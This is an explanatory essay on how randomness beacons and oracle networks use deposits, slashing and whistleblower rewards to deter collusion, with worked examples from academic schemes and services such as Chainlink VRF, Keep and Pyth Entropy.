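Whether 20 seconds per hash is slow enough depends on the odds of winning. If one ticket in a million wins, finding one takes an average of a million hashes, or 231 days. If one in a thousand wins, it takes about five and a half hours, which is well within a typical ticket sale. The 20-second figure also comes from a 2012 paper. If a joint hash took 20 milliseconds, conspirators could find even the one-in-a-million ticket in five and a half hours. Three participants with 67 shares each would have enough shares to do this.

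This assumption seems to me the weakest, because it gets weaker as computing improves and a larger reward for informants does not strengthen it.

### One coin to save a large bet

Card and dice games need several random numbers in a row. Yakira and colleagues show how a losing gambler could exploit the obvious approach of generating a new key for each number.

Suppose Dave has bet 80 coins on a card game and expects to lose after a bad first draw. The game now needs a second random number, so registration opens for a new key. Dave deposits one coin, joins the key generation and deliberately breaks its rules. The run fails, so the game has no number to continue with and refunds its players. Dave loses his one-coin deposit but recovers his 80-coin bet.

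The low fine for spoiling key generation was harmless in the single lottery because nobody had bought a ticket yet. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* already called the low cost of failure at this stage a weakness. Raising the fine to match the largest bet would bring back the large deposits that the threshold scheme was meant to avoid.

The solution is to generate one key before the game starts and use it for every draw. The participants keep *x* secret throughout. For draw number *i*, they jointly sign the number *i*, each making a partial signature with their own share. Any 201 partial signatures combine into the full signature, which serves as the random value. As in Ethereum's beacon, only one signature is valid for each draw, and anyone can check it against *X*. By the time Dave knows he is losing, it is too late to spoil the key generation. He would have to block a draw instead, which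 takes 100 shares.

Using a single key for every draw also gives conspirators more to gain. drand is a public beacon that also produces its values from a shared key, and its *security model* warns that anyone who collects more than a threshold of shares can generate all future values. A conspiracy that would have learned one result early can now learn all the remaining ones. The 100-coin cap therefore has to cover the total at stake in all the remaining draws, so 300 deposits can protect ten draws worth just under 10 coins each, but not ten worth 100 each.

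## Whistleblowing when colluders post deposits of their own

A contract can detect a missing number, but it can't detect participants secretly pooling their key shares to learn a number early. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, describe the same problem for groups that share a decryption key. If enough members collude, they can sell a working key that reveals nothing about who sold it.

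The escrowed lottery beacon pays informants to expose such leaks, but only works if no participant is rich enough to guarantee their own silence. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, drop this limit and work out how much money conspirators need to keep each other quiet. (Omertà is the Mafia's code of silence.)

### What an informant can prove

The cryptographic part of a whistleblowing protocol lets at least one conspirator prove that a leak happened, and prevents anyone from producing such a proof if too few members colluded to cause a leak. In the financial part, a contract checks the proof and redistributes the members' deposits.

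In a beacon such as drand, each random value is the members' joint signature on the round number. If round 500 is due at noon and Carol already has its signature at eleven, at least *t* + 1 members must have signed early. A public log of completed rounds lets the contract check that round 500 isn't out yet.

Carol can submit a zero-knowledge proof instead of publishing the signature. The proof shows that she knows a valid signature for some unpublished round without revealing the signature, the round or her identity. The contract can pay her reward to a new account.

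The method requires a random value that anyone can verify without a separate proof. Some verifiable random functions produce such a proof alongside the value, so conspirators could pass on the value alone. The recipient could bet on it but couldn't prove to the contract that it was genuine.

### A reward that works without side contracts

Suppose five members run a beacon, and all five must collude to learn a number early, so *t* = 4. The leak earns each of them *V* = 100 coins. The contract can't distinguish two informants from one who reports twice, so payments depend only on the number of reports. Reports stay sealed until the reporting period ends, so members can't react to each other's reports.

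Under a simple rule, each member deposits 101 coins. If any reports arrive, the contract confiscates every deposit. It pays the informant 104 coins if there is only one report, and pays no reward if there are two or more.

If everyone else stays silent, Carol gains 3 coins by informing, so silence isn't stable. Once she informs, the other four each lose 101 coins, 1 more than they earned from the leak. At least one member can therefore expect to lose money and will refuse to join, which stops a conspiracy that needs all five.

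Kelkar and colleagues require this to hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which members don't randomise their choices. In such an equilibrium, no member can gain at any stage by changing their plan, so a promise to stay silent counts only if keeping it is still worthwhile when the time comes.

### The conspirators' own contract

Conspirators can make that promise worth keeping by studying the beacon's rules and then writing a contract of their own. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. Suppose each of the five locks 4 coins in the contract, and it destroys all 20 if anyone informs. By informing, Carol would now gain 3 coins from the beacon but lose 4 from the collusion contract. So everyone stays silent, keeps the 100 coins from the leak and gets the 4 coins back.

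Anonymous reporting doesn't protect Carol, because the collusion contract punishes everybody. Identifying the conspirators doesn't help the beacon either, since in this example all five are already known to have taken part.

Kelkar and colleagues prove that a large enough collusion deposit defeats any reward rule financed by the members' deposits. If *n* members each deposit *D*, an informant can collect at most *nD* and loses her own deposit, so she gains at most (*n* − 1)*D*. If every conspirator has locked that amount in the collusion contract, none can profit by informing.

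Paying rewards from another source would only raise the amount the conspirators have to lock. It could also tempt members to leak a number just to report it.

### How a small deposit can withstand a larger one

The beacon can still give conspirators a financial reason to inform. Kelkar and colleagues propose a deposit of *V* + *γ*, plus a small amount to break ties, where *γ* is the extra security the designer wants. A single informant receives slightly more than (*t* + 1)(*V* + *γ*), but two or more reports again earn nothing. This rule withstands any collusion contract that takes at most *tγ* from each conspirator.

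With *γ* = 50, each of the five members deposits 151 coins, and a single informant receives 754 of the 755 coins deposited. If the conspirators each lock 200 coins in their own contract, the most the rule can withstand, they have three options.

- **Everyone stays silent.** Carol can gain 754 − 151 − 200 = 403 coins by informing, even if the collusion contract destroys her deposit.
- **Carol informs by agreement and shares the reward.** The other four have each earned 100 coins and lost 151, so they need 204 coins between them to break even. The collusion contract can take only Carol's 200, because the reward goes to an account that she alone controls.
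- **Two or more members inform.** Everyone loses 151 coins, and there is no reward to share.

In each case, either someone has a reason to break the agreement or someone ends up worse off than by staying honest.

The second option is viable if Carol locks slightly more than 204 coins. She informs, collects 754 coins and compensates the others from her collusion deposit. The group recovers all but one coin of its deposits from the beacon and keeps the 500 coins from the leak. The other four don't have to lock anything in the collusion contract.

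Kelkar and colleagues prove that when only one member holds the proof, no rule with the same deposit does better. Their result for several holders covers only rules that meet certain conditions.

The multiplier *t* applies only to *γ*, not to the whole deposit. In the example, a deposit of 151 coins withstands 200, because the first 100 coins only offset the gain from the leak. Larger groups do better. The table shows this for a total gain of 500 coins and *γ* = 50, omitting the tie-breaking amounts.

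| Members needed for a leak | Gain per member | Deposit per member | Largest collusion deposit withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 20 | 25 | 75 | 950 |
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 4,950 |

In Kelkar and colleagues' own example, an extra $1,000 from each of 1,000 members withstands collusion deposits of about a million dollars each.

### Reporting yourself

A member can't invent a leak, but *t* + 1 members can cause one and report it themselves. Suppose the beacon has 11 members and *t* = 4, so any five members can learn a number early. A report costs every member 151 coins, because the evidence doesn't show which five colluded. If the five report themselves, they lose 755 coins in total and receive 754, so they don't profit. The escrowed lottery beacon pays out every deposit, which makes self-reporting profitable for members who collude.

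The small loss does little to protect the six innocent members, who lose 906 coins between them. Five members with a grudge could inflict this damage at a cost of one coin.

Conspirators may also be able to share a reward without trusting Carol, by setting up a joint account that automatically reports the leak and divides the payment. If all five members of the smaller beacon do this, each recovers 150.8 of their 151 coins and keeps the 100 from the leak, without posting a collusion deposit.

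Kelkar and colleagues counter this with a larger deposit and a smaller reward. In the five-member example, each member would deposit 176 coins, and an informant would receive 379 of the total 880. A planned report then costs the group 501 coins, more than the 500 it earned. If Carol informs alone, she still gains 3 coins after losing a collusion deposit of 200. Alternatively, the contract could require informants to prove that one person controls the account.

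A beacon could also cancel the draw after a report, so the colluders never collect the 500 coins. But this would let them discard results they dislike. Under the 754-coin reward, five members who trust each other could look at the result early and report themselves if it was bad, getting a new draw for one coin. The smaller reward raises that price to 501 coins. As under the restart rule, the price must exceed what a new draw is worth to them in order to deter them.

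### Insuring the beacon's users

All these payments depend on *V*, which is unknown for a public beacon. Kelkar and colleagues suggest that a client, such as a casino, declare how much it could lose and pay the members a premium to increase their deposits. If someone proves a leak, the contract compensates the client up to the declared amount. With several clients, the deposits have to cover the sum of their declarations. The scheme still doesn't cover anyone who bets on the public number without buying insurance.

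A dishonest casino could exaggerate its losses and collude with the members. Kelkar and colleagues argue that this can't be profitable, because the casino's compensation comes from the members' deposits. The argument holds if every member colludes, but not if innocent members lose their deposits too.

Suppose the casino is insured for 500 coins and conspires with five of the 11 members. A report brings the informant 754 coins and the casino 500, a total of 1,254. The five members lose 755, so the conspirators gain 499 coins, minus the premium, at the expense of the six innocent members. To prevent this, the contract would have to verify the casino's losses or identify the members responsible.

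### Evidence that joint computation can't avoid

As in the escrowed lottery beacon, members could avoid producing evidence by using secure multi-party computation to find a winning ticket without anyone seeing the signature.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prevent this for a secret that a dealer splits among a group. Reconstructing the secret requires solving puzzles that are easy for one computer but not for a joint computation. The version that needs all members works as follows.

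1. For each puzzle, every member picks a random number. Combining these numbers by XOR would give *X*, which nobody knows yet. The dealer picks a short random number *Y*.
2. The members and the dealer jointly compute the hash *Z* = H(*X*, *Y*) without revealing their inputs. They send *Z* to a smart contract that holds the members' deposits.
3. After setting up many such puzzles, the dealer encrypts the secret with a key derived from one bit of each *Y*, and sends the encrypted secret to the members.
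4. When the secret is due, the members send their numbers to one of the group, who computes each *X* and tries possible values of *Y* until the hash matches *Z*.

Anyone who solves a puzzle early knows an *X* and *Y* that hash to *Z*, and can submit them as evidence. The contract then takes the deposit of the member they accuse. An honest member's random number stays secret until the due date, so nobody else can work out *X*, and even a dealer who conspires with all the other members can't frame the honest one.

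The guarantee also covers partial leaks. If conspirators reconstruct the secret only one time in ten, they produce evidence about one time in ten.

#### What it costs

The puzzles must be too hard for conspirators to solve by joint computation before the secret is due. If they can jointly compute *σ* hashes in that time, an honest reconstruction needs about 8*σ* to 16*σ* ordinary hashes.

For example, at 20 milliseconds per joint hash, conspirators could compute about 30 million in a week. With 128 puzzles, honest members would then need around 270 million ordinary hashes, or nine minutes at two microseconds each. Setting up the puzzles takes 128 joint hashes, which would take less than three seconds at 20 milliseconds each, or 43 minutes at the 20 seconds per hash that Yakira and colleagues cited.

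A threshold version requires more computation because it needs separate puzzles for every pair of members, so the number of joint hashes grows with the square of the group's size. With 100 members and 128 puzzles per pairing, the dealer would take part in about 1.3 million joint hashes. At 20 milliseconds each, these would take seven hours if done one after another.

The scheme's security depends on *σ*. If conspirators find a much faster way to hash jointly, they can recover the secret without leaving evidence. The designer can make the puzzles harder, but this also makes more work for honest members. The scheme also assumes that no group large enough to reconstruct the secret has complete mutual trust, since such a group would have no informant.

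In a beacon, no dealer may know the result in advance, so each member would have to act as dealer for their own contribution. This would multiply the cost by the number of members.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) remove the need for honest members to do the joint hashing. Their version also produces evidence when conspirators use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract, to help reconstruct the secret.

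### Comparing the guarantees

Dziembowski and colleagues show that evidence of collusion will exist, but not how large a reward would persuade someone to submit it. Kelkar and colleagues work out the reward, but their evidence for beacons requires somebody to see the random value. A designer could combine the two approaches, since Kelkar and colleagues' payment rule works with any proof of collusion.

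*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) focuses on protecting innocent members. In an ordinary threshold scheme, any sufficiently large group could have recovered the secret, so one group of conspirators can blame another group. Gong and colleagues limit which groups can recover it.

For example, seven members can form seven overlapping groups of three, so that any two members share exactly one group. If two conspirators report a leak, their names identify the third, and the other four keep their deposits. However, three absent members can be enough to block the result, whereas blocking takes five in an ordinary scheme where any three of seven can recover the secret.

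| Design | Evidence | Who loses a deposit | Joint secret computation | Collusion deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelkar and colleagues, for beacons | a random value before it is due | every member | can avoid producing evidence | withstands up to *tγ* per conspirator |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | a solved puzzle | an identified conspirator | produces evidence while joint hashing is slow | can deter informants |
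| Gong and colleagues, restricted groups | knowledge about the secret | conspirators who don't report in time | produces evidence if anyone learns about the secret | can deter informants |

### Attackers with more money

A collusion deposit costs little if it works, because the conspirators get it back. At 5% annual interest, locking up a million dollars for a week costs about $960. The defence therefore depends more on whether the conspirators can raise the money than on what the deposit costs them.

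Kelkar and colleagues argue that borrowing doesn't solve this problem for the conspirators. If Carol can walk away from the loan, losing the collusion deposit doesn't hurt her, so she informs and leaves the lender with the loss. A careful lender would therefore demand collateral she may not have.

A rich outsider with a large bet on the number could instead pay for silence by offering each member a bonus if nobody informs before the draw. In the five-member example, informing earns 754 − 151 = 603 coins, so each bonus must be higher than that. Paying all five would cost her just over 3,015 coins, which she wouldn't get back. If only Carol learns the number, the outsider needs to pay only Carol. Larger deposits raise the price, but a valuable enough bet can still cover it.

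The outsider might also buy the number and place the bets herself. She would then hold the evidence, so the members would want her to lock a collusion deposit. Kelkar and colleagues point out that in a permanent service, the members' own deposits can stay locked indefinitely. The outsider could therefore wait until she got her collusion deposit back and then inform on the members. To prevent this, they would have to keep her deposit locked forever, which few buyers would accept.

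This advantage largely disappears for a beacon, because the evidence expires when the number becomes public. The outsider's collusion deposit only has to stay locked until then. The beacon could extend the period by letting her post a hash of the signature and her account address before the draw, then reveal both months later to claim the reward. The members would then have to keep her deposit locked until the deadline for such late claims, and leave their own deposits in the beacon for as long.

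## Oracle networks that put stakes behind randomness and data

A developer who needs random numbers for a lottery contract will usually find it easier to buy them from an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with outside information, than to recruit a group of depositors. A contract can't look up a price on a website or generate its own random numbers, because every computer on the network has to run the same program and reach the same result. The large oracle networks mainly supply prices, and several also sell random numbers. Some advertise that their operators have money at stake, but a stake behind the prices doesn't necessarily protect the random numbers.

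### A number that comes with a proof

Chainlink, the best-known oracle network, sells random numbers through a service called VRF, named after the verifiable random function it uses. Suppose Alice runs a lottery contract and Carol operates the Chainlink node that serves it.

1. Alice's contract closes ticket sales and sends a request, with a fee, to Chainlink's contract.
2. Carol's node waits until several more blocks have followed the one with the request.
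3. The node computes the random number and a proof. According to Chainlink, the inputs are block data that nobody knew at the time of the request and a secret key that Carol committed to earlier.
4. Chainlink's contract checks the proof and passes the number to a function in Alice's contract, which picks the winner.

In a common construction, Carol's secret key is a number *k* and her public key is *K* = *g*^*k*. She hashes the input to a group element *h*, computes *γ* = *h*^*k*, and hashes *γ* to get the random number. The public key fixes *k*, so each request has only one correct *γ*.

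Nobody else can recompute *γ*, so Carol has to prove that she used the right key. She picks a fresh random number *r* and computes

*c* = H(*h*, *K*, *γ*, *g*^*r*, *h*^*r*) and *s* = *r* − *ck*.

Carol publishes *γ*, *c* and *s*. The contract computes *g*^*s* × *K*^*c* and *h*^*s* × *γ*^*c*. If her answer is honest, these equal *g*^*r* and *h*^*r*, because *s* + *ck* = *r*. Hashing them with the other values then gives *c* again. If Carol had used a different exponent for *γ*, she would have needed to know *c* before computing the hash that produces it in order to pass this check.

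### What the operator can still do

Carol sees the number first and can refuse to deliver it, though she can't choose it. Whether refusing helps her depends on what Alice's contract does when no answer comes.

Suppose the contract takes even-money bets and refunds them if no number arrives within a day. Carol's friend Dave bets $10,000. Carol delivers the number only if Dave would win; otherwise she withholds it and he gets a refund. This raises Dave's average profit from zero to $5,000. A contract that requests another number instead of refunding bets follows the restart rule and has the same weakness, as Chainlink warned users of the first version of VRF.

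Chainlink's *VRF Security Considerations*, which covers the current version, calls any repeat request or cancellation an incorrect use of the service. Without a refund, Dave loses his stake whether or not Carol answers, so he gains nothing from her silence. But under this rule, a broken node can leave honest players' money stuck.

Players can sometimes withhold results themselves. If the function that receives the number fails, the service doesn't call it again. For example, a game might create a random item in that function and immediately send it to the player's own contract. That contract could reject ordinary items, which would make the whole function fail, and the player could then try again if the game allowed it. Chainlink advises developers to store the number first and act on it in a separate transaction.

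Block producers also have some influence, because they could rewrite recent blocks to move the request to a different block and get a new number, though they couldn't tell in advance whether it would be better. Waiting for more blocks makes this more expensive, and Chainlink tells developers to base the wait on the value at risk.

A block producer who works with Carol is much more dangerous. Dedaub's *Chainlink VRF V2 Audit* points out that anyone with the node's secret key can calculate the result for a given block, which contradicts Chainlink's earlier statement that the worst a compromised node could do was fail to respond. Before publishing the block that contains the request, the producer could reorder its transactions, compute the random number for each version and publish the best one. With 1,000 versions to choose from, a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance would win 63% of the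 time. Carol would answer promptly with a valid proof, so she would avoid any fine for silence or wrong answers.

### Chainlink's stakes cover a price feed

Version 0.2 of Chainlink's staking programme, which opened in November 2023, secures the feed that reports the price of ether in dollars on Ethereum. Chainlink names no other service as covered, and says that operators who serve only uncovered services can't be slashed. An operator of VRF, Chainlink's randomness service, therefore forfeits no stake under these rules for withholding a number.

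Even for the price feed, the only stated fault is downtime. If the feed publishes nothing for more than three hours, anyone with a stake can raise an alert, though only operators can do so in the first 20 minutes. Each operator serving the feed then loses 700 LINK, Chainlink's token, and whoever raised the alert receives 7,000 LINK. An operator may stake between 1,000 and 75,000 LINK, so the fine is 70% of the smallest stake but less than 1% of the largest.

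The reward equals ten operators' fines, so if ten operators could together stop the feed and one of them raised the alert, the group would get back everything it lost. This is the two-account trick again, but here the other operators, who did nothing wrong, also pay fines.

The programme's total size overstates how much money is at risk. It can hold 45 million LINK, but 40.875 million of that is reserved for members of the public, whose stakes can't be slashed in this version. The operators' allotment has room for 55 maximum-size stakes. If all 55 operators served the feed, an outage would cost them a total of 38,500 LINK, less than 0.1% of the full pool.

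*Chainlink 2026*, a guide by the validator company Everstake, describes the 700-LINK fine as still current. Chainlink has described two possible extensions, neither of which is in force today. Later versions may cover more services, and under a published design called super-linear staking, each service agreement would define when a node's stake can be slashed. The design would concentrate the confiscated deposits in one informant's reward, so that a briber would have to offer every node more than that reward.

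### A beacon that gave up its stakes

The Keep beacon is the only service in this group that has penalties specifically for random numbers. It now belongs to Threshold Network, whose token is T. In its second version, any 33 of a group's 64 members can produce a number by signing the previous one. Besides the fines for silence and for misusing the group's key, Keep Network set a fine of 50,000 T for submitting a malicious result when a group generates its key. Whoever reports a fault receives 40% of a notification reward for a missing number, 50% for misuse of the key and all of it for a malicious result.

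The fine for silence starts only after 1,280 blocks, which is more than four hours on Ethereum today. Members who have already worked out the number can therefore withhold it for four hours without being fined and bet on it in the meantime. If the group still hasn't answered after 5,760 blocks, the contract dissolves it and asks another group. The second group has a different key, so it produces a new random number.

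Threshold runs tBTC, which holds bitcoin in shared wallets and issues matching tokens on Ethereum. Threshold Network's *Wallet Generation* explains that the beacon picks 100 signers for each new wallet, and that any 51 of them can move its bitcoin. One operator can fill several of the 100 places. In the document's example, an operator with 35% of the total weight has a 0.074% chance of getting at least 51 places, enough to control the wallet alone.

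The largest existing wallet held 1,177 bitcoins, according to the *Beta Staker Consolidation & Fund Migration Plan*. Suppose the next wallet, which starts empty, eventually holds as much, and a bitcoin is worth $50,000. A second draw would then be worth 0.074% of $59 million to that operator, or about $44,000.

To block a number, she needs 32 of the 64 places in the group that produces it. With 35% of the weight, she gets that many about 1% of the time. Her fine would then be 32 × 1,000 T, or $800 at the price of $0.025 per token in Threshold Network's February 2025 proposal, *amended TIP-092*. Her gain would be more than 50 times that, so the fine is far too low to meet the deposit condition for the restart rule.

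Since then, the network has largely dropped staking for security. Token holders voted 95% in favour of ending rewards for staking behind tBTC and keeping a fixed list of approved, paid operators. A code change by the developer pdyraga (2025) then replaced the staking contract with an allowlist. Operators no longer need to stake tokens, and the function that used to seize a stake now only records reports of misbehaviour.

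That change applies only to the wallets, and the beacon's own contract still contains its table of fines. But fines can only be taken from a deposit, and most of the reasons for operators to keep one are gone. According to *Wallet Generation*, an operator's chance of selection now depends on the allowlist, and Threshold Network describes staking T as a way to get discounts on bridge fees. The beacon's penalties therefore probably have little money behind them.

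### Band, Oasis and Pyth

Band runs its own blockchain, where validators stake BAND tokens and answer requests for data. The chain can slash them for signing contradictory blocks or for a long absence from block production. The penalty for missing an oracle request is milder. The validator stops receiving requests, and the income from them, until it reactivates itself, which by default it can do after ten minutes. A random number from Band's VRF service comes with a proof, so here too the operator can withhold the number but not alter it.

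Oasis is a blockchain that runs contracts in separate environments called runtimes. Oasis' *Runtime compute slashing* lists three reasons for confiscating a stake: signing contradictory messages in the main chain's consensus, submitting an incorrect result for a runtime, and signing two different results for the same round. A node doesn't lose its stake under these rules for contributing nothing to the chain's random beacon, but it does lose the chance to be picked for committee work in the next epoch.

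The rule against incorrect results could matter for contracts that draw random numbers inside a runtime, since a node that reported a false number would break it. The rule wouldn't catch a node that leaked the right number before reporting it. The specification also lets a runtime receive a percentage of the fines for bad results. If insiders control both the runtime's account and the node at fault, this reduces their net penalty.

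Pyth Network's Entropy is a commit-reveal protocol between two parties. The provider prepares a long chain of hashes and commits to the last one, much as in Ethereum's early designs. For each request, it reveals one earlier link, which the protocol combines with a number from the user to produce the result. The provider can't change its link, but it can compute the result as soon as it sees the user's number and then withhold the link.

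Users could also stall an early version of Pyth's protocol by not revealing their number, according to a warning in Pyth's sample coin-flip code quoted in a forum question, *Generating user Random Number*. Pyth Network's *Announcing Entropy V2* describes a simpler option, in which the contract generates the user's number itself. The user then has nothing to withhold, but the contract can draw only on blockchain data, which a block producer can influence. A provider who colludes with the block producer could therefore steer the result, as with Chainlink.

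Pyth Network's randomness service, Entropy, requires no deposit from its providers. Pyth launched a staking programme in 2024 that can slash up to 5% of the stakes behind inaccurate data, but the programme covers price feeds, not Entropy. Pyth asks Entropy's users to accept the risks of outages, provider failures and manipulation.

| Service | Who stakes | Fault that costs a stake | Size of the fine | Who receives it | Does it protect random numbers? |
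|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink VRF | operators of the ETH/USD feed | feed silent for over three hours | 700 LINK each | 7,000 LINK to whoever raises the alert | no |
| Band VRF | Band's validators and their backers | contradictory blocks, long absence | a share of the stake | nobody (destroyed) | no, a missed request only brings a suspension |
| Keep beacon, as written | operators, at least 100,000 T | missing number, malicious key result, misuse of key | 1,000, 50,000 or 100,000 T | reporter gets a notification reward | yes, but stakes have largely gone |
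| tBTC wallets since the allowlist | nobody | none | none | nobody | no |
| Oasis | validators and compute nodes | contradictory messages, incorrect results | set by the chain or runtime | partly the runtime, for runtime faults | only if a runtime reports a false number |
| Pyth Entropy | nobody | none | none | nobody | no |

The best-documented slashing of a randomness service among these networks is still that of Keep's honest operators in November 2020. It shows that the slashing mechanism worked, but not whether it would have stopped a cheat.

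### Future income as a deposit

Operators of these services can fairly reply that they have more to lose than their stake. A node that cheats may lose its customers and years of fees. Chainlink's 2021 white paper calls this the future fee opportunity and treats it as a form of stake. The argument has some force for VRF, because unanswered requests stay visible on the blockchain, and an operator who often fails to answer will look either incompetent or dishonest.

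To compare this with a deposit, let *F* be an operator's yearly profit from honest work, *i* the interest rate, *q* the yearly chance that the work would have ended anyway, and *δ* the chance that cheating gets the operator excluded. The expected loss of future income is then about

*L* = *δF*/(*i* + *q*).

Cheating doesn't pay if the net penalty plus *L* is at least as large as the gain from withholding.

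Threshold's budget allows a rough estimate of what an operator would lose by being excluded. Threshold planned to spend about $500,000 a year on 21 operators, or about $24,000 each. Suppose half of that is profit, the interest rate is 10%, and the contract has a 20% chance of ending in any year. If cheating always leads to exclusion, an operator who cheats stands to lose $12,000/0.3 = $40,000. That is 50 times the $800 fine in the wallet example, and close to the $44,000 that a fresh draw was worth there. If cheating leads to exclusion only half the time, the expected loss falls to $20,000.

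The threat of losing future income can deter cheating without requiring honest operators to lock up money, as a deposit does. It can also cover faults that no contract can detect, because customers may leave on suspicion alone. But future income reflects the average value of the work, while an attacker can wait for the most valuable draw. Pyth Network's *Fees* explains that each provider sets one fee per blockchain, so a lottery with a $10 million jackpot pays the same for its random number as a coin toss for a dollar. The larger jackpot increases the potential gain from cheating without increasing the income the provider would lose.

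A thousand small games don't have this effect if the operator would have to cheat in many of them to earn much, because others would notice the repeated silences. To cheat for one large prize, the operator needs to stay silent only once, which might be mistaken for a power cut. With the same figures, a lottery that redraws after a missing number and gives the attacker's tickets a 10% chance of winning is safe up to a jackpot of $400,000. If it instead uses a fallback number that the attacker can compute, the limit is $40,000.

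An operator that is about to leave also has no future income to lose. Threshold's migration plan removed 17 nodes from the list of operators but needed them to stay online, because they still held shares of the keys to old wallets with more than 6,000 bitcoins. The risk was smaller because 16 of the 17 were spare nodes of companies that kept another place on the list, so only one company was leaving altogether.

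Known companies can also be sued, and they could lose other customers. Threshold Network's *The Path to Permissionlessness* gives a more practical reason for restricting the list, which is that the network's signature scheme can't identify a signer who disrupts the process. Threshold reported in January 2026 that it had run for more than five years without a security incident. That record is encouraging, but it comes from a closed group, and an anonymous operator who can return under a new name has much less to lose.

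### A vote on a mineral deal

A March 2025 dispute over a reported fact, rather than a random number, shows what can happen when bets exceed the penalty. The betting site Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million in trading volume.

Polymarket used an oracle called UMA to settle such questions. Someone proposes an answer and backs it with a bond, typically $750. If others keep disputing it, people who have staked UMA's token decide by a commit-reveal vote. Voters in the minority lose about 0.1% of their stake, which goes to the majority.

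The vote settled the market as "yes" in late March, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. According to a widely shared account, one large holder had cast about five million tokens from three addresses, a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its users' expectations and its own guidance, but it refused refunds, arguing that the market hadn't failed.

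Nobody has shown publicly that the large holder had money on the result, so this may have been a bad decision rather than a theft. The incentives were still lopsided, because a small bet could have earned enough to cover the fine. A fine of 0.1% on five million tokens is 5,000 tokens, worth less than $10,000 at the time. "Yes" shares had cost about nine cents shortly before and each paid a dollar, so someone who bought $1,000 worth would have made about $10,000.

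The fine also applies only if the manipulation fails, because a voter who pushes through a false answer is in the majority. She pays nothing and collects a share of the honest voters' fines. The larger deterrent is the value of her tokens. Five million of them were worth millions of dollars, and a scandal that cut the price by a tenth would have cost their owner far more than the fine. Like future income, this deterrent protects small markets better than large ones, and it doesn't stop a voter who rents or borrows the tokens.

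A VRF isn't open to this kind of attack, because a proof shows which number is correct and a majority can't vote for another one. But a fixed penalty can still become too small as bets grow, since people can bet on random numbers too. Majority judgment is also a problem wherever operators decide among themselves who has misbehaved. In Keep's beacon, 33 members of a group can sign a statement that others have been inactive, and the accused then lose their rewards for two weeks. Keep Network acknowledges that colluding members could abuse this, but considers abuse unlikely because it requires so many signatures and most of the signers would gain nothing.
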